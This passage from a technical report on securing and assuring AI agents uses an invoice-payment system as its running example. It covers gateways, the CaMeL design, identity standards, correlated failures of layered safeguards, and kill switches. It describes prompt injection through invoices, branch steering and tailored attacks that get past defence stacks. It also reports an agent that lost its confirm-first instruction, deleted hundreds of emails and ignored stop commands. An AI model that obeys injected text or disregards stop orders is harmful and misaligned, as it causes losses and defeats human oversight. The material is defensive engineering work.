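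Li tested the method on two real changes. When the judge moved to a new version, the method correctly identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. It cost about 64% as much as having an expensive judge score every item.

If alarms about the agent and the judge occur close together, the method attributes them to the judge. A real decline in the agent's work could therefore go unnoticed for a while if it coincided with an update to the judge. If the invoice company controls when the agent and the judge change, it can reduce this risk by never changing both at once.

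## Limits enforced outside the model

Testing and monitoring show how often an agent fails, but neither prevents the first wrong payment. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes fail and use ordinary software to control which of its actions take effect. The lookup program in the invoice example does this for one rule, and designers have extended the idea to whole agent systems.

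### Why the model should not be the boundary

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) argues against relying on the model to enforce limits, because its behaviour varies, nobody can verify its reasoning, and it reads text that attackers can write. A control that depends on the model behaving well fails whenever someone manipulates the model or it makes a mistake. Errico instead puts the security boundary at the tool call, a structured request whose contents a program can check without knowing why the model made it.

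Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that acts as a reference monitor and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. An attacker can keep trying until one request gets through, and a skilled one would search for wording that the model misjudges. The researchers doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a model. They suggest correcting its decisions with reliable information from outside it. The supplier register provides this information in the invoice system.

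An instruction to a model can also disappear. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* gives a second-hand account of a February 2026 incident in which Meta's director of AI alignment told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. The agent lost the instruction when it compressed its context, but it still had full access to her email and deleted hundreds of messages. It ignored typed commands to stop, so she had to disconnect the hardware. If the mail server had required confirmation for bulk deletions, losing the instruction would have mattered much less.

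### One payment, step by step

AARM, published in February, is an open specification for software that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose the invoice company builds a gateway that follows the specification and requires a person to approve any payment over £5,000. A genuine invoice for £6,000 arrives against a £10,000 order.

1. The payment agent proposes a payment. Its request names the tool (the bank queue), the operation, and the supplier, order number, amount and account. The gateway holds the request and attaches a record of the task so far.
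2. The gateway checks identity and permissions. It confirms which agent is asking, which service account it uses, whom it acts for and what each of them may do. It also checks that nobody has revoked those permissions.
3. The gateway applies the company's policy. The account must be in the register, and the order's running total must stay within the approved amount. AARM has five possible decisions: allow the action, refuse it, change its inputs, ask a person, or wait for missing information. This payment passes both checks but exceeds £5,000, so the gateway asks a person.
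4. A member of the finance staff reviews the request and approves it. AARM recommends refusing a request if nobody answers in time. The gateway should then repeat the checks on the account and the total, because either could have changed during the wait.
5. The gateway submits the payment with a credential that works only for this operation and soon expires. The payment agent never holds a password for the bank queue.
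6. The gateway writes a signed record of the request, the identities, the policy, the approver and the result. It records refusals in the same way. Auditors can check the signature later to see whether anyone has altered the record.

An injected instruction can change what the agent proposes, but it cannot change the rules that the gateway applies.

Errico presents no working system, attack tests or other evaluation of the specification, and defers measuring the delay that the checks add. The specification includes a simple conformance check for each requirement, such as submitting a forbidden action and confirming that it does not run. Passing them would show that a product has the required functions, but not how well it withstands an attacker.

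The requirements also have gaps. Narrow credentials are only a recommendation, so a vendor could call a product AARM-compliant even if its agents keep broad, permanent access. The core requirements forbid any mode that lets actions through without a policy check, but one of the proposed designs allows this when the checking software is unavailable.

Some of AARM's decisions also depend on whether an action fits the user's original request. To measure this, Errico suggests converting the request r and the action a into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculating

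distance = 1 − cosine(r, a)

A large distance suggests that the agent has drifted from its task. Checking the distance could catch an agent that starts reading strategy documents while preparing for a routine meeting. It would do little against invoice fraud, because a payment to the wrong account looks almost the same as a payment to the right one. It also makes the security decision depend on a trained model again, so an assurance case should rely on the fixed rules and treat the distance as an extra alarm.

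### Sandboxes and other routes

A gateway can only check actions that pass through it. Errico compares four places to put the checks.

| Location | What the software can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Between the agent and its tools | The tool, the operation and its inputs | The agent may reach a system by another route |
| Inside the agent's own software | The same details and the whole conversation | Faulty or malicious code can call a tool directly |
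| In the operating system | Files, network connections and programs | It cannot tell what an action means |
| Inside a vendor's service | Whatever the vendor reveals | The customer has to trust the vendor's checks |

A sandbox can close the other routes. It is an environment where an agent can run code but reach only approved files and network addresses. The invoice company could run each agent in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the gateway. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, suggests sandboxes for agents on people's own computers. These agents often run under the user's account, with all the user's access.

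Browser agents are harder to restrict because the same kind of click can open a menu or send money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the browser's messages to websites rather than the agent's clicks. These messages show what a click would do, but the system needs website developers to help explain them.

The right limits also depend on the task. An agent asked to comment on one item in a project tracker needs access only to that item's comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the limits must change, and by then the agent may have read hostile text. Clearing its context would be safe but would lose useful information. The invoice company has an easier job because its agents do the same narrow tasks every day, so staff can set the limits beforehand.

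### Separating instructions from data

A gateway checks an action after the model has chosen it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also limits how untrusted text can influence that choice. It combines two language models with an ordinary program called an interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL assumes is trustworthy, and writes a plan as a short program. It does not read the untrusted data.
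2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or document, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed form, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

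For an invoice, the plan might be to extract the details, compare them with the order and submit a payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step that emails the supplier register to a fraudster. The instruction could still make that model return the fraudster's account number, so the company needs a policy that accepts account numbers only from the register.

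If its interpreter and policies are correct, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan and that values reach tools only where the policies allow. It does not guarantee that the values are true. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice company could not use this policy, because every amount comes from an invoice. It would have to accept the invoice's amount and rely on the purchase order to limit it.

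Untrusted data can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". If the plan pays invoices for delivered goods and holds all other invoices, a false delivery note could trigger a payment.

### Security results and lost usefulness

*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Singh also used. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

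| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there were no attacks, the agent using it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. The privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any data, which is difficult for a weak model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the share of tasks completed with CaMeL differed by more than 25 percentage points between models.

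*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against agents using the MiMo-v2.5 model. In two other trials, an agent was told to follow a file's instructions precisely, and it wrote a loop that carried out whatever tool calls the file specified. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agents became far less useful. Much of CaMeL's security therefore comes from its policies, and separating the two models is not enough. Another system in the same comparison, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without that loss of usefulness, so the loss may be avoidable.

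CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two injections as successful. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted this as a success. In the other, a document directed a payment, which is outside CaMeL's threat model. But the invoice company's agents exist to pay what documents ask for. Separating instructions from data does not show whether an invoice is genuine, so the company still needs its purchase orders and register to detect false ones.

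CaMeL gives up some dynamic planning, because the privileged model commits to a program before the agent has read anything. In return, software can inspect the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks plans against rules that cover several actions. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the checker rejects it before any tool runs and shows the privileged model a path that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan. The checker can reject some safe plans because it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times.

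*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents. For either version to be reasonably useful, the researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's results to that tool's description, because the plan has to process results that the model has not yet seen. They call this a modest, one-time job, but a tool update that changes the format could break new plans until someone corrects the description.

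*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies the same separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The largest models kept up to 57% of their performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, so performance on a single attempt is likely to be lower.

### Who is acting, and for whom

Both gateways and policies depend on knowing who made a request, but people often give agents the same passwords or access tokens they use themselves. According to *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), if an injected instruction makes such an agent export a customer list, the logs show a legitimate employee running a legitimate export, with no sign that a machine did it. NIST's August post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates the agent.

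Several standards can help with this. The table shows how each could apply to the invoice system.

| Standard | Purpose | Use in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own cryptographic identity | Shows that a request comes from the payment agent |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens that grant access | Lets the payment agent submit payments |
| OAuth token exchange | Names the person who delegated a task and the agent acting for them | Records that the agent acts for the finance manager |
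| DPoP | Makes the sender prove that the token is its own | Makes a token copied from a log hard to misuse |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes permissions in detail | Limits a token to one £6,000 payment |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry authorisation details along a chain of calls | Keep that limit in place as agents hand over work |
| AuthZEN | Provides a common way to request policy decisions | Lets the gateway consult a separate policy program |

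Handovers between agents are the least settled part. In the invoice system, the finance manager delegates work to the reading agent, and the work then passes to the checking agent and on to the payment agent. The bank queue must be able to check that the payment agent is acting, that it acts for the finance manager, and that it may make only this payment. Each handover should pass on less authority than the one before. Otherwise, the payment agent could have the manager's power to approve a £50,000 contract.

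NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that OAuth's patterns for acting on someone's behalf suit a single handover but do not fully cover a chain of agents. Darinor says nobody enforces the chain yet. NIST presents Transaction Tokens as an emerging way to narrow authority along a chain.

Current agent protocols do not require all of these protections. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. But token exchange, DPoP and detailed authorisation requests are optional additions to OAuth, and without them an agent may still hold a broad token in its user's name. Signing agent cards is also optional in A2A.

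In a paper NIST published in February, Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series on agent identity. The planned project will initially cover agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so a supplier's agent that sends invoices to a company would probably fall outside it.

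Commercial products are already appearing. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

### How enforced limits can fail

An agent can misuse an action it is allowed to take. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". In one of Errico's examples, an agent with write access to a database reads an error message that recommends deleting a table, and deletes it. The agent's credentials are valid and the policy allows the deletion. Narrower permissions reduce such damage, but an agent that can do useful work can usually do some harm with the same access.

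Policies can also be wrong. If someone sets the approval threshold at £50,000 instead of £5,000, the gateway will apply the wrong threshold to every invoice. This mistake is easier to find than a model's occasional error, because a reviewer can read the policy and a test will give the same result each time. If a policy is too strict, staff may add exceptions to get their work done and forget to remove them.

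Approvals can become routine. The NIST post compares this to attacks that send people repeated login requests until they accept one without thinking. If the invoice company handles 5,000 invoices a month and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all would take staff about 42 hours a month. If only 2% need approval, it would take 50 minutes, and staff would be more likely to read what they approve. NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of planned actions together. These would suit a system like CaMeL, which produces its plan before the work starts.

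Attackers can forge approval prompts so that people see one action and authorise another, according to research cited by Errico. The invoice company's gateway should therefore build the approval screen from the actual payment request and the register, not from the agent's summary. NIST warns of a related risk in MCP, which lets agents ask users for more information partway through a task. An agent could use this to ask for a password, and the protocol's guidance warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

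The enforcing software can have faults too. Suppose the gateway compares an order's earlier payments with the approved amount but forgets to add the new payment. After one payment of £6,000 against a £10,000 order, it would allow another £6,000. Errico acknowledges that the gateway becomes a valuable target and that an attacker who controls it defeats every guarantee. The gateway is part of the trusted computing base, along with its policies, its keys and the machines it runs on. However, engineers can keep it small and review it as ordinary code.

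A test of this software should not depend on whether the model resists an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes limits on delegation, describes an evaluation with 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The researchers inserted the malicious tool calls themselves, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The invoice company could test its gateway the same way, by sending forbidden payments to it directly.

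## Combining layers into one assurance claim

The invoice company now has several kinds of protection: agents it has tested, a gateway that checks payments, and staff who approve large payments. To make one claim about the whole system, it has to work out how much protection these provide together. That depends on how the company arranges them and whether they fail on the same invoices.

### Two meanings of "layered"

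Some writers on AI security use "layered" to mean evidence gathered at different stages of a system's life, and others use it to mean separate checks that an action passes through.

Qi and colleagues describe layers by stage. Before release, engineers analyse hazards, set limits and attack the system in tests. During training, developers try to make unsafe behaviour rarer. While the agent runs, software restricts its tools, looks for anomalies and reverses actions where it can. Afterwards, staff study logs and failures and use them to update the original threat model and tests. A company that rents its model cannot control training, so it has to rely more on the other three stages.

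In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) instead stack controls in seven layers, from infrastructure and data to access management and monitoring. They validated the design by matching the layers to twelve of the attacker tactics in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The match shows that at least one layer is responsible for each of these tactics. It includes no failure rates, so the company cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is to get past all seven layers.

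### Three contracts for a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to attach probabilities to a sequence of checks. Each of their three layers has an assume-guarantee contract, under which the layer guarantees a property with a given probability if its inputs meet an assumption. One layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

The example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and hydrated, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan, which then goes through three layers.

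1. The user layer checks intent and policy before the robot observes its surroundings. It assumes that an authorised person made the request. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during a rest period, or goes through a bathroom with the cameras on. It guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no policy.
2. The operational layer checks whether the surroundings are ones for which engineers have certified the robot. It assumes the user layer's guarantee. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in room 15, so it blocks that visit. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so it imposes a speed limit. It guarantees that the robot stays within certified conditions.
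3. The functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen. It assumes certified conditions and the speed limit. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of the arm as it hands over the water. It guarantees that there is no collision or excessive force, and that any violation triggers a correction or a safe stop.

Information also travels back up the layers. If someone has moved the furniture in room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the functional layer reports the obstacle and the system can make a new plan.

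The order depends on when information becomes available. Software can compare a plan with policy before the robot moves, but it can't check the light in a corridor until a sensor has measured it.

### The probability that every guarantee holds

Bensalem and colleagues count the system as safe only if all three guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability gives

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_U is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds. The next factor is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and the last is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. The formula is exact no matter how the layers depend on one another.

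Someone who knows only the three separate probabilities can still use a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2)

If a system is safe whenever the guarantees of its three layers all hold, the worst case is that no two layers ever fail in the same run, so their failure rates add up. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the failure rates total 3%, and the system is safe in at least 97% of runs. If each holds with probability 0.60, they total 120%, which gives no useful lower bound on safety.

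For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues choose illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The bound is 0.77, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 0.787. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional probabilities could be higher. With 0.94 and 0.96 for the second and third factors, the chain rule gives 0.857. The 0.95 is based partly on AgentSpec's figure for how much unsafe code it stopped, which is overstated.

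The paper's tighter "lower bound", which adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together, is too high whenever all three layers fail in some runs, because it ignores those runs. In the care-robot example it gives 0.830, above the 0.826 that the paper calculates exactly from the same inputs. The chain rule's 0.857 is different again, although both formulas are exact, because the inputs describe two different systems. The 0.857 requires the user and operational layers to fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the 0.826 calculation assumes 2%. The chain rule and the simple bound are sound, but the tighter bound is unsuitable for certification.

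### When any one check can stop an attack

The care robot needs every guarantee to hold, whereas with redundant checks against the same attack, only one has to catch it. Three checks that each miss 10% of fraudulent invoices together miss only 0.1% (0.1³) if they fail independently. If they all miss the same invoices, they still miss 10% together, and two of the checks add nothing.

Shared failures therefore have opposite effects in the two arrangements. If each layer's failure rate stays the same, failures that coincide affect fewer runs, so a chain of guarantees holds more often. Redundant checks become weaker, because they are more likely to all fail on the same run. An assurance case has to state which arrangement it relies on before it combines any numbers.

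For two redundant checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two checks tend to miss the same attacks. If each check misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.4, then 4.6% of attacks get past both checks, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

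### Measured dependence

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for checks on agents' actions. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules each checked every action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
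| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two language models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks, and the rules combined with one model were equivalent to about two. Using models from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with one another.

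Improving one check may also add nothing to the combined layers' coverage. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting only outright blocks as catches. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that any group of three language models had let through.

The good result for pairing rules with models is less certain than the bad result for pairing two models. The 1.3% is based on only seven cases that both checks missed, and Yang's planned test for independence did not succeed, so the study found no dependence but did not establish independence. On another research team's set of risky code snippets, where every check missed most cases, the pairs of rules and models fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in one of the three original collections, which covered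 subjects they were not written for, so even if their misses were independent of the model's, they would let through about half of what the model missed there.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as a catch. One of the language models referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, and changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The invoice company could use the lower figure only if its finance staff review the referrals and refuse the harmful ones.

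Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around chat models, not agents. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, attacks succeeded against the combined safeguards more often than estimated from separate measurements of each one. In one test, the combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. A safeguard that rewrites a request changes the input to the next one, so rates measured separately may no longer apply.

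### Defences that get in each other's way

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 published defences against prompt injection in 66 configurations. Most configurations were single defences or stacks of up to four. The main tests used AgentDojo. The table shows four configurations, and its last column gives the results of attacks the researchers designed against each complete stack.

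| Defences | Normal tasks completed | Success of standard attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44%, depending on the stack they targeted |
| Marks around outside text, and fewer tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| A checker for tool calls, and removal of command-like text | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Four defences, including the checker and the removal | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

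The stack of four had a perfect score against standard attacks, but it completed only 2 of 40 normal tasks, and an agent that can hardly do anything is also hard to misuse. Against tailored attacks, it did no better than the pair in the second row. Each figure in the last column comes from 100 runs, so a measured 8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and the three stacks may be equally secure.

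Chen and colleagues examined the 38 normal tasks that the stack of four defences failed. Thirty failed because of how the defences interacted. For example, one defence added marker characters to all outside text, including file numbers. The agent then tried to open file "3" under its altered name, and the tool returned an error because no such file existed. A fix that recorded where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, and still no standard attacks succeeded.

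The order of the defences also matters. One defence removed commands from outside text but skipped very short strings. When the marking defence ran first, it made a file's title, "Help me", long enough for the other defence to process, and the agent ended up copying only "me". Reversing the order fixed the problem. An assurance claim about a stack therefore has to specify the order of the defences and what passes between them, and the company has to test the stack as assembled.

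### Whether software agents need three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design must have at least three separately certified stages. A policy check has to come before action, because physical actions are often irreversible. A check on the surroundings needs sensor data, and a check on movement needs the robot to be moving. A design with fewer stages must therefore leave something unchecked or hide the three stages inside one component. That last option makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender could say that any working two-stage design really has three.

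The argument is convincing for the robot but less so for agents that act only in software. The proof assumes that some runs will go wrong during movement even in certified conditions. A payment is a single request with no movement to control, though it can go wrong in a roughly similar way, since the connection to the bank could drop after the payment went through and the agent might then pay again. But the proof also requires a fixed verdict on the surroundings before execution starts. In the invoice system, that would leave a gap between the final check of the records and the payment, and someone could change the register during it.

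The user layer fits poorly too. It approves a plan before the system observes anything, but whether a payment is allowed depends on the invoice, the order and the register. Agents also plan as they go, so a single policy check at the start would miss later steps. The proposal is sound in its principle of checking each property once the necessary information exists and stating what each check passes to the next, but its use of three layers remains unproven for software.

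The proposal covers single agents and focuses on safety, with little on attacks. For systems with several agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each message's authority back to a verified person. Without this layer, the checking agent could satisfy its own contract and still act on a false claim from the reading agent.

### Estimating the probabilities

The steps in an agent's run are not independent trials, and layers that use the same language model can all fail for the same reason. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that could help, but they describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. Some of the methods allow each step to depend on earlier ones, and another estimates how long a system runs before its first unsafe output. No single method accounts for dependent steps, different kinds of layer and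 shared model failures together.

Counting whole tasks instead of steps avoids much of the difficulty. It also takes fewer trials than combining separate estimates for each layer. If the company wants 95% confidence that all three guarantees hold for at least 97% of invoices, 99 invoices without a failure are enough. To reach the same conclusion through the lower bound, it must show that each guarantee holds at least 99% of the time. That takes 408 trials of each layer without a failure, because the 5% allowance for error has to cover three estimates. Separate estimates are worth the extra trials when nobody can test the whole system, or when evidence about one layer stays valid after another layer changes.

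### Replacing a model

Bensalem and colleagues accept that a new language model invalidates the probabilities. The wording of the contracts can stay the same, but engineers have to re-estimate every rate from new runs.

In Yang's tests, error rates differed widely between two models judging agents' actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 3.8% of harmful actions and Sonnet 5 missed 17.0%, but Sonnet 5 raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless actions, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Yang delivered the test cases to the two models in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the gap. The pattern of shared misses hardly changed. Language models still tended to miss the same actions as each other, and there was no such tendency between the models and the rules. A company that switched models could therefore reasonably keep pairing rules with a model, but it would need to measure the error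 rates again.

The invoice company might not know that the model had changed. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the field in each call's record that named the version. The older version answered 79% of the harmful cases in one collection and 32% in another, so the substitution could have distorted a comparison between the two collections. The company should log that field for every call and treat an unexpected value as a change to the system.

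Some evidence remains valid when an agent's model changes. If the payment agent's model is replaced, the code review of the lookup program still applies, because it covers any request the agent could make. The measured miss rate of a language model that screens payments no longer applies, even if the screening model is unchanged, because the agent may now propose different payments.

For smaller changes, Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts that weaken gradually. If conditions drift slightly from what a layer assumes, its guarantee would lose a little strength instead of becoming void. This requires a way to measure the drift. Changes in speed and time are easy to measure, but no suitable measure exists for plans written in ordinary language. Similarity between texts can mislead. For example, an invoice with one wrong digit in the account number is almost identical to the correct one,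 but the money goes to the wrong account.

### From normal use to attack

A failure rate applies only to inputs like those it was measured on, and an attacker will choose different ones. The care robot's 0.90 for the operational layer assumes that nobody is trying to deceive it. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted subject, and 71% when the requests were disguised. Their example assumes a purpose-built checker, so the 71% does not apply to it directly. But a system can never be safer than its weakest layer, so if the operational layer did fail that often, the system could be safe in at most 29% of runs.

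Tests of stacks support the same conclusion. Against Chen and colleagues' three defended stacks, standard attacks succeeded between 0% and 0.4% of the time, and tailored attacks between 8% and 11%. The strongest safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another. Yang's measurements involved no adaptive attacker, and Yang warns against treating them as evidence of protection from one.

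The chain rule still holds under attack, but its probabilities must be measured under that attack and measured again for a better one. An attacker can't cause misses in a correct lookup program that nothing can bypass, so the company should base its claim about unknown accounts on that program and treat the language models as additional protection.

### Replies to other views

Bensalem and colleagues regard training safety into the model itself as a useful complement to contracts, but doubt that it can replace them, because certification needs parts that people can examine separately. They accept the objection that a guarantee should be absolute where that is possible, but argue that variable models and imperfect sensors rule it out for a whole system. This is fair for the robot, but one component can realistically give an absolute guarantee of a narrow property, as a correct lookup program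 does.

Three successive checks also take time. The authors limit the proposal to agents whose planning can accommodate them, and note that some checks could run in parallel. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the tool-call checker and the removal of command-like text raised the average time for a normal task from 15 seconds to 935. Such a delay would matter little when paying a supplier on 30-day terms, but would be too long for a customer waiting in a chat window.

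The last objection is that a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking everything. The authors concede that their contracts don't cover usefulness, but they cite VeriGuard's test results as a sign that the conflict between security and usefulness is manageable. The stack that finished only 5% of its tasks shows that this conflict can also be severe, so an assurance case should include a claim about completed work as well as one about blocked attacks.

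### Assurance cases for agents

Finished assurance cases for named agents are hard to find in the research literature, which has more on methods for building them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) presents one such method. It cites a safety case for a machine-learning component in a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. That component has one narrow job, whereas a case for the invoice agents would have to cover tools, memory, permissions and several models that change at different times.

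A full case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Reviewing even a much shorter case by hand after every model update would be slow, so the paper proposes using language models to help, with a person still in charge of the review. Yang's results suggest some caution, because if a language model approves payments and a similar model reviews the evidence about those approvals, both could overlook the same mistake.

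## Governing agents in operation

The invoice company now has evidence about its agents and controls, but somebody must still decide whether it justifies letting the agents pay suppliers. No test can settle this, because a failure rate that one company can absorb might bankrupt another. Governance assigns such decisions to named people in advance, so that nobody has to improvise during an incident.

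### Authorising an agent

The company should first ask whether the work needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that cutting back a low-value repetitive process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. If most suppliers could send invoices in a standard electronic format, an ordinary program could read those and leave only the rest to the reading agent. In a blog post on 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly told organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs before they deploy it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

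The person who authorises the agents should be answerable for the money the agents could lose. Here that is probably the finance director. The engineers and the security manager supply the evidence, so if they also approved the agents, they would be judging their own work. A written authorisation should state which tasks the agents may do, the maximum amount, the supporting evidence and the expiry date.

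The finance director needs that evidence in terms of payments. Suppose the security manager reports 299 test invoices without a failure. This supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The company handles 5,000 invoices a month, so a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 50 failures a month. The director might accept that for invoices under £500 but not for larger ones.

Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes a stricter test from the NCSC guidance, that an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand an agent's actions might rule out every agent built on a language model, since nobody can fully explain why a model chooses one action over another. The requirements to monitor and contain them are more useful, because engineers can check whether a log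 records every payment and whether the gateway stops a forbidden one.

The NCSC also advises organisations to start small, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The company could begin with low-value invoices from long-standing suppliers and have staff check every payment. These checks would provide evidence of how the agents behave in the company's own work, though only while they are under review.

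### Stopping and restarting

The agents should be easy to stop and hard to restart. If 5,000 invoices arrive evenly through the month, the agents handle about seven an hour. If a fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and the only person who can stop the agents returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, the agents will have processed about 430 invoices in between.

Anyone on duty in the finance office should therefore be able to close the bank queue without asking permission. The switch that closes it has to act on the gateway and the agents' credentials, so that it works even if an agent ignores an instruction. Mascellino reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting an agent's connections to the network and to the servers that run its model.

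Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for containment that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking normal operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. The invoice company's tree would be short. Staff should close the queue whenever they are in doubt, because suppliers on 30-day terms lose little if a payment is a day late. A hospital or power company would face a harder choice.

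*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US guidance issued in October calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. That makes sense for restarting, but a pause that has to wait for an executive could come too late. The invoice company would do better to let junior staff stop the agents but let only the finance director restart them.

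### Changes that need a new review

An authorisation applies to a particular system doing particular work. Reviewing everything after every small change would be too slow, so the company needs to decide beforehand which changes put which evidence in doubt.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent gets a new model | Measured failure rates for the agents and for any model that screens payments | Repeat the trials on the whole system, but keep the code review of the lookup program |
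| The reading agent gets a new tool | The threat model and the list of possible paths to the money | Look for new paths, then test them |
| An agent gets permission to edit the supplier register | The claim that the lookup program protects payments | Review the whole case before granting the permission |
| The limit for payments without human approval rises from £5,000 to £20,000 | The director's judgement of an acceptable loss | Ask the director for a new authorisation |
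| Staff update one supplier's bank details | Nothing in the case, if two people check the update | Follow the ordinary procedure |

Raising the payment limit requires a new decision because each undetected mistake could now cost four times as much, even though the agents, tools and models are unchanged and the old test results remain valid. An increase in the number of invoices has a similar effect.

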